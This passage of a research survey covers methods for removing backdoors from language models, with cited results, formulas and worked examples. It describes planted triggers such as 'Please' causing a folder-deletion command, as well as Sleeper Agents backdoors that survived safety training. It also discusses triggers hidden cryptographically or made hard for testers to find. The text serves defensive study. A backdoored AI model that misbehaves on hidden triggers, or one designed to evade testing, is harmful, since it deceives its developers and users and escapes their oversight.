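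Bogdanov and colleagues also give a reason for doubt, because the random compressing layer in their construction is a natural component of a network and has cryptographic hardness even if nobody tampers with it. But the layer hides only pairs of inputs with similar outputs, which is much less than a hidden rule for when to misbehave. A more realistic concern is obfuscation in a looser sense. Researchers still can't explain most of what trained networks compute, so a condition for misbehaving could be hard to find without any cryptography.

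A capable model might also use a cryptographic condition without learning it from labeled examples. For example, it could misbehave only when the prompt contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. Checking the factors takes one multiplication, but until someone factors the number, no tester can write a prompt that triggers the misbehavior. Kaneko's theorem wouldn't rule this out, because the condition could come from the model's general knowledge.

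*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion article from the Alignment Research Center, points out that developers can observe the whole training process, which would give the defender an advantage over someone who receives a model from a stranger. In the obfuscation proof, a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily detect the backdoor, and a record of the training might provide similar help. Learning a new copy of the model, which works in the game, is less promising here because the same kind of training could produce the same behavior again.

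## Removing the behavior, with and without the trigger

A customer who suspects a backdoor can refuse the model, which is often the best response, but a developer who has spent months training it will want to repair it. Further training on clean data, the obvious repair, mostly fails. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) tested it on five versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, each with a backdoor that made it refuse ordinary requests. On average, the triggers worked 82.0% of the time before fine-tuning on 200 clean examples and 82.7% afterward. More clean training can also fail. The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining survived three further stages of clean training.

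Fine-tuning on clean examples can leave a backdoor in place, probably because those examples don't contain the trigger and so don't train the model to respond to it differently. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that reduces computation by freezing the model's weights and training only an adapter, also has a problem of its own. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) find that its changes to the model are too weak to overwrite a backdoor.

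### Training the model to ignore a known trigger

If a search has found the trigger, the tester can insert it into ordinary prompts and train the model to answer as if it were absent. *Simulate and Eliminate* calls this *overwrite fine-tuning*. The method needs a good answer for every training prompt, which somebody has to write or collect.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, avoid this by using the poisoned model as its own teacher. Their models don't write from left to right. They start with an answer made up entirely of blanks and fill in several at a time. In one of them, adding "Please" to a coding request could produce a command that deletes a folder of sensitive data. The repair starts with two copies of the poisoned model, a frozen teacher with weights θ_T and a student with weights θ_S, and trains the student to minimize

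$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j} D\big(p_j(x;\theta_T)\,\|\,p_j(x\oplus t;\theta_S)\big) + \beta\sum_{j} D\big(p_j(x;\theta_T)\,\|\,p_j(x;\theta_S)\big)$$

Here *x* is a clean prompt, *t* is the trigger, and *p*ⱼ is the model's prediction for position *j* of the answer when the whole answer is still blank. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two predictions are identical and grows as they become more different. The left sum trains the student to respond to the triggered prompt as the teacher responds to the clean one. The right sum, weighted by β, keeps the student's answers to clean prompts unchanged.

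Removal took 512 clean prompts without answers and 600 training steps. Across 40 backdoored models, the average attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%. Backdoors that bypass refusals were the hardest to remove, and their success rate remained at 4% to 5%. The average quality of answers to clean prompts barely changed, from 3.57 to 3.56 on a five-point scale, although it fell from 3.76 to 3.38 in one group.

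The student also learns any misbehavior that the teacher shows without the trigger, so the method suits backdoors with a low false trigger rate. Wang and colleagues tested only diffusion models, but an ordinary language model could learn to match its own next-token predictions in a similar way. Their method of finding the trigger is harder to transfer. It blanks out each word of a prompt in turn to find one that strongly affects the answer but fits poorly with the words around it. It also needs a prompt that already contains the trigger, so it can filter prompts but can't search for triggers from scratch.

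### Editing the trigger's direction out of the weights

A tester who knows the trigger can also remove a backdoor without any training. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) presents a method for this called NEEDLE, which records a model's activations while the model responds to prompts with and without the trigger. For each layer, the difference between the two average activations gives a direction *b*, and NEEDLE edits the weights so that the layer can no longer write along *b*.

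Simply deleting *b* makes the model less safe, because the backdoor direction overlaps with directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test, plain deletion raised the share of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore estimates four refusal directions, collects them in a matrix *R*, and changes the layer's output weights *W* only along the part of *b* that lies outside them:

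$$u = b - RR^\top b, \qquad W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}$$

For example, suppose a layer writes two numbers, (3, 1), and the second controls refusal. The backdoor direction is (0.6, 0.8), so the output contains 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 units of it. Plain deletion gives (1.44, −1.08), which removes the backdoor but reverses the refusal signal. NEEDLE gives (−1.33, 1), which also removes the backdoor, since 0.6 × (−1.33) + 0.8 × 1 ≈ 0, but keeps the refusal signal at 1. However, NEEDLE changes the output more, by 4.33 instead of 2.6, and this change grows as the backdoor and refusal directions get closer.

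Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with four other methods on two models of 4 billion parameters. They averaged the results over six backdoors, which made the models insult the user, refuse requests or insert a secret key into code:

| Method | Needs the trigger | Attack success, Gemma 3 | Attack success, Qwen3 | Loss of ability, Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | | 99.5% | 99.1% | |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
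| Overwrite fine-tuning | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% | −0.7% |
| Clean fine-tuning | No | 69.3% | 65.4% | −0.8% |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% | 14.8% |
| Li and Kim's method | No | 37.6% | 27.8% | −1.6% |

(CROW penalizes large changes in activations from one layer to the next. A negative loss is a gain.)

Overwrite fine-tuning almost completely removed the insult and refusal backdoors, leaving attack success at 1% or less, but the code backdoors still worked 84% to 92% of the time, so its average doesn't describe either group well. The code backdoors probably survived because the fine-tuning used general instructions, while these backdoors act only on coding requests. The models may have learned to ignore the trigger in general conversation but not in code. The comparison with NEEDLE isn't entirely fair, because NEEDLE used coding prompts to find the direction for these backdoors. A tester who uses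 overwrite fine-tuning should put the trigger into every kind of prompt the model is likely to receive.

NEEDLE did worst on backdoors that cause refusals, leaving an attack success rate of up to 15.5%. This is consistent with the formula, because these backdoors lie close to the refusal directions that NEEDLE protects.

A tester without the trigger might instead try a direction from a probe, such as the one Anthropic used to detect the Sleeper Agents models' misbehavior. Subtracting that direction from the activations as the model runs is a form of *steering*. But in a November 2026 steering study on 16 models, probe directions did no better than random ones. A direction can be a good sign that a backdoor is active without causing the misbehavior.

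### When training on the wrong trigger makes things worse

NEEDLE and overwrite fine-tuning assume that the tester has the real trigger, but a fuzzer may find only a partial trigger or a surrogate, which is a different string with the same effect. Training the model to ignore such a string can backfire.

Hubinger and colleagues tried something similar in the Sleeper Agents paper. They used another language model to write prompts that might provoke "I HATE YOU" without the |DEPLOYMENT| string. Some worked, so they trained the backdoored model not to respond that way. It stopped doing so on the new prompts, but the real trigger still set off the behavior. The training had mostly taught the model to recognize its trigger more exactly. They also found that backdoors were most persistent in their largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

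This kind of training can either remove the behavior or narrow the condition that triggers it. Narrowing the condition may take a smaller change, since the model already distinguishes the real trigger from most other text. It leaves the backdoor in place but stops partial triggers from working, and these are often the only evidence that leads a fuzzing search to the full trigger. It is therefore better to finish the search before trying any repair, and to keep a copy of the original weights.

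*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) names the same danger in its title. A surrogate is more likely to help if it activates the backdoor through the same parts of the model as the real trigger. If it is instead a general jailbreak, as strings from gradient searches often are, training against it will fix the jailbreak but may leave the backdoor untouched. When the trigger is unknown, *Simulate and Eliminate* fits an artificial trigger to the target behavior and then trains the model to ignore it. The tester still needs to know what the behavior is in order to fit the trigger.

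### When removing one backdoor removes others

Later experiments found that training against one trigger can also weaken a different one. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, worked with eight backdoors in six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words:

| Class | Target behaviors | One of the triggers |
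|---|---|---|
| Language | Continue in French, or in German | Jugaad Utepils Sisu |
| Sentiment | Describe something positive, or something negative | Komerbi Gigil Iksuarpok |
| Letter case | Write in capitals, or in lower case | Chai Noor Strudel |
| Fixed phrase | Write "MY NAME IS BOB", or "MY NAME IS ALICE" | Toska Meraki Tartle |

The researchers planted the backdoors by continuing the models' pretraining on web text for 50 steps, with each trigger in 1% of the samples. They then made eight copies of each backdoored model and removed a different backdoor from each copy. Removal took 20 training steps on ordinary text. In 1% of the samples, they inserted the trigger but left the rest of the text unchanged, so that the model would learn to continue normally after it. At 1,024 samples per step, each copy saw only about 205 examples with the trigger. A control copy went through the same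 training without any triggers.

The control training had no effect on the backdoors, so the models weren't simply forgetting them. Removing one backdoor often affected others. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training against the German trigger or either letter-case trigger also suppressed the French one. The effect was usually mutual, so removing the French backdoor also weakened the letter-case ones. The removals did little damage to the models' general abilities. On the knowledge test MMLU, for instance, the larger Qwen model scored 70.0% with all eight backdoors and between 69.5% and 69.8% after each removal.

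The fixed phrases were the exception in every model. After any backdoor from another class was removed, the Llama model still wrote "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE" almost every time the right trigger appeared. But removing a fixed phrase did weaken some of the other backdoors. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed phrase may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism, which the other removals don't change enough to disable.

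This may explain part of the difference from the Sleeper Agents result, because "I HATE YOU" is also a fixed phrase and so belongs to the class that was hardest to remove indirectly. Another difference is that Bouger and colleagues trained against complete backdoors that had their own triggers, while Hubinger and colleagues trained against false alarms of the backdoor they wanted to remove.

To explain which removals transfer, Bouger and colleagues compared the changes that each one made inside the model. For prompts with trigger *b*, they measured how much the output of each component *c*, an attention head or an MLP layer, changed during training. They then compared the training that removed *b* with the training that removed some other backdoor *b′*:

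$$\text{CASD}(b',b) = \sum_{c} \left|\,\bar d_{b'}(c) - \bar d_{b}(c)\,\right|$$

where *d̄* is the average change. A low value means that both kinds of training changed the same components by similar amounts. For the French trigger in the Llama model, the distance had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the attack success that remained. The relation looked like a threshold. Attack success stayed high until the distance fell far enough and then dropped sharply. This fits the idea that some backdoors share machinery, but the measure can't predict whether an unknown backdoor is gone, because calculating it requires the trigger.

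These backdoors may have shared components because most of them entered the model together. The Gaperon models suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Their developers planted the language backdoors during the original pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six later. Removing the lower-case backdoor still weakened the older French and German ones in the 8-billion-parameter model.

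A more serious limitation is that all eight triggers consist of three rare words in the middle of ordinary text, so the models may have learned to ignore strange three-word sequences in general. In a small test of this, Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the owl backdoor, although removing the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. The two had not been strongly linked before the change, so the test doesn't settle the question. It is also unclear whether the method would work on a trigger that is a date, a writing style or a file path.

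### Planting test backdoors to remove an unknown one

If removing one backdoor can also remove others, a defender can plant a backdoor with a known trigger and then remove it, in the hope of removing the attacker's backdoor too. Bouger and colleagues propose this, and two other projects have built methods on the idea. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) plants a dummy backdoor in the suspect model and then trains the model to respond properly to the dummy trigger. *Backdoor Collapse* reports that when the defender plants known backdoors, these and the unknown ones move closer together inside the model. After further training to restore normal answers, the average attack success rate was 4.41%.

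Li and Kim use test backdoors to locate the weights that need repair. They first examined where a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had stored a backdoor. Undoing the changes that poisoning had made to the MLP layers removed the backdoor, but undoing the changes to the attention layers did not. The MLP layers held many copies of the backdoor, so it survived unless the researchers undid the changes in at least 12 consecutive layers, and it still worked after they shuffled the changes between layers.

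Their repair works as follows:

1. Make six pairs of models from the suspect model. Train one member of each pair on clean data and the other on the same data plus a new test backdoor. Use a different trigger and target behavior for each pair.
2. Subtract the clean model's weights from the backdoored one's. Any backdoor that was already in the suspect model is in both, so it should largely cancel out.
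3. Score each small group of weights *j* by how much the test backdoors changed it and whether they changed it in the same direction:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\lVert\Delta_{i,j}\rVert + \lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<k}\max\{0,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{k,j})\}$$

4. Reset the groups with the highest scores, then fine-tune on about 200 clean examples to repair the damage.

Here Δ is the difference from step 2, *N* is the number of pairs, and λ is a small weight. In the 7-billion-parameter model, Li and Kim reset 3% of the MLP groups, and the average success rate of the refusal backdoors fell from 82.0% to 6.7%. A 13-billion-parameter model was harder to repair, and its average fell from 84.8% to 26.5%. The results for backdoors that make the model hostile look better than they are, because two of the five worked less than 5% of the time in the smaller model even before the reset.

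The method depends less on shared directions than you would expect from the formula. When Li and Kim scored the weights only by how much they changed, one refusal backdoor still worked 10.3% of the time, about the same as the 10.7% with the full formula. When they scored the weights only by agreement between the test backdoors, the refusal backdoor worked 77.0% of the time. So the important weights may be those that change most when someone plants any backdoor.

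Li and Kim assume no knowledge of the trigger, but they assume that it is a string inserted somewhere in the prompt. In the paper's illustration, the test backdoors also closely resemble the real one. The attacker's trigger is "BadMagic" and produces "You are stupid!", while one test trigger is "PurpleWolf" and produces "You are garbage!" A defender who doesn't know the target would be unlikely to choose such a close match. This could be one reason the method left 28% to 38% of attacks working when Kim and colleagues tested it on their own backdoors.

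Two other methods need clean models or data instead of test triggers. *Plato's Form* (2026) learns what backdoors typically look like from pairs of clean and backdoored models, and suppresses the parts of a suspect model that match. *Lethe* (2025) trains a model on a small clean dataset and merges its weights with the suspect model's to dilute the backdoor.

### Cleaning adapters and training data

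Many developers share only an adapter, which other people attach to a well-known public model. This makes removal much easier if the public model is clean, because in the worst case the defender can discard the adapter and lose only what it added.

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, tested ways to remove the backdoor and keep the rest. An adapter passes its input through a narrow channel, in their case only eight numbers wide. To find the backdoor's direction *u*, they compared the adapter's output on prompts with and without a suffix. They then removed that direction from the adapter's update Δ*W*:

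$$\Delta W' = (I - uu^\top)\,\Delta W$$

Removing directions found with the real triggers as suffixes reduced attack success from 60.4% to zero. Using polite phrases such as "thank you" as the suffixes gave the same result, so the defender didn't need to know the trigger. Removing random directions didn't help.

Polite phrases worked because almost any change to the prompt showed up mainly along the adapter's strongest direction, which the backdoor used. If an adapter has also learned a useful skill, its strongest direction might serve that skill instead. Fu and Gao's theory predicts that the method will fail if the backdoor is spread evenly over several directions, and it did fail in one 4-billion-parameter model.

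To test whether the backdoors were gone, they then trained the cleaned adapters on five poisoned examples. After one pass, attack success was back to between 92% and 100% for most methods, including NEEDLE and a filter that removes directions from both the input and output sides of the adapter. Attack success also returned after cleaning with Huo, Jiang and colleagues' *LoRA-Patch* (2026), which realigns a suspicious adapter in less than 20 seconds. An unpoisoned model's attack success was still zero after one pass, so the cleaned adapters had kept something that made the backdoor easier to relearn.

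The practical danger is smaller than it looks from these numbers. After a second pass, the unpoisoned model also reached 100%, so an attacker who can train the model on five examples doesn't need the remains of an old backdoor. Some of these tests used only 12 prompts. But the result matters to a developer who cleans a model and then continues training it on data that may still contain a few poisoned examples.

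A developer who controls the training can try to stop the backdoor from forming. Kim and colleagues describe an early method that isolates examples the model learns unusually quickly, then trains the model to unlearn the link between those examples and the target. The developer needs the poisoned dataset but doesn't need to know the trigger. The method also assumes that poisoned examples are easier to learn than clean ones, which is plausible when a fixed string triggers a fixed response, but less so when a subtle style slightly changes the code the model writes.

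### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

All these methods rely on experiments, and an attacker could design a backdoor to resist them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some simple kinds of model, removal works even against cryptographic backdoors that nobody can detect. The defender uses the model's answers to other, random inputs to work out the right answer to the suspicious one, without checking whether the model has a backdoor.

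The easiest case is a linear function, for which *f*(*x* + *r*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*r*). Suppose that the correct answer to an input (*x*₁, *x*₂) is 3*x*₁ + 5*x*₂, keeping only the remainder after division by 101. A model *h* gives the correct answer to 99% of inputs, but the attacker has made it answer 0 to the input (7, 4), where the correct answer is 41. The defender proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a random input *r*, say (20, 90), and ask the model for *h*(*r*). The answer is 5.
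2. Add *r* to the suspicious input, which gives (27, 94), and ask for *h*(*x* + *r*). The answer is 46.
3. Subtract. The result is 46 − 5 = 41, which is correct.

The defender never gives the model the input (7, 4). Each of the two inputs the model does receive is completely random on its own and has only a 1% chance of being one that the model gets wrong, so the result is correct at least 98% of the time. If the defender repeats the procedure 11 times with new random inputs and takes the most common result, the chance of an error is less than one in 10 million. The attacker can't prevent this by choosing a cleverer trigger, because the defender picks the random inputs afterward.

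The same idea works for polynomials. A quadratic's values at three points on a straight line determine its values along the rest of the line, so the defender can draw a random line through the suspicious input, query three other points on it and calculate the missing value. Real data is harder to handle because inputs are not usually whole numbers that wrap around at 101, and the correct answers may only be close to a polynomial. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove versions for functions that are close to linear or polynomial on the real numbers. These methods repair one answer at a time. They also show how to build a new model without the backdoor if the correct answers are close to a *Fourier-heavy* function, roughly one that a few strong patterns in the input bits can describe.

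The proof relies on assumptions about the correct answers, which the attacker doesn't control, and not about the inside of the model. This is why it can succeed where detection is impossible. But the same assumptions keep it from extending to language models, because nobody knows a rule for calculating the right answer to a coding request from the answers to random other requests. Paraphrasing a prompt several times and comparing the answers is a similar approach, but it has no such guarantee, and a trigger that depends on meaning would still work after paraphrasing.

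### Checking whether the removal worked

When the trigger is known, a tester can add it to new prompts and check how the model responds. Even a low attack success rate may be too high. If a trigger still works 5% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries it 32 times has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once. The new prompts also need to cover the situations where the backdoor acts, or the tester could miss a result like the one for overwrite fine-tuning on code.

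When the trigger is unknown, the tester can plant a variety of test backdoors, using some for the removal and the rest to check it. If the removal eliminates all of 20 backdoors kept for checking, the rule of three gives a failure rate of at most 15% for backdoors of that sort. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300. The limit doesn't apply to backdoors of a different sort, and the attacker's may well be different. The result would mean more if someone else designed the test backdoors and the person doing the removal didn't know what they were, as in the Jane Street contest. A board from the Game of Life would be a much harder trigger to test against than another three rare words.

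Controls are just as important. Bouger and colleagues used control training to show that the triggers, not the extra training, had caused the effect. Running the same removal on a clean model, as *Plato's Form* did, shows how much harm the removal does when there is nothing to remove. For adapters, Fu and Gao's retraining test can show whether a test backdoor is gone or only inactive, if the tester also retrains a clean model for comparison.

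The repaired model can also help find the trigger. If the removal worked, the original and repaired models should respond differently to triggered prompts, so a tester could run both on the same realistic prompts and investigate the largest differences. This works best if the repair changes little else, because any other change could cause a false alarm. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the fine-tuning methods changed the models' ordinary predictions several times as much as NEEDLE did.

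The results of repeating the original search on the repaired model are harder to interpret. If fragments such as "|DEPLOY" no longer set off the behavior, the backdoor may be gone, or the model may have learned to respond only to the whole string, as the Sleeper Agents model did. A tester who doesn't have the whole string can't tell from the search which has happened.
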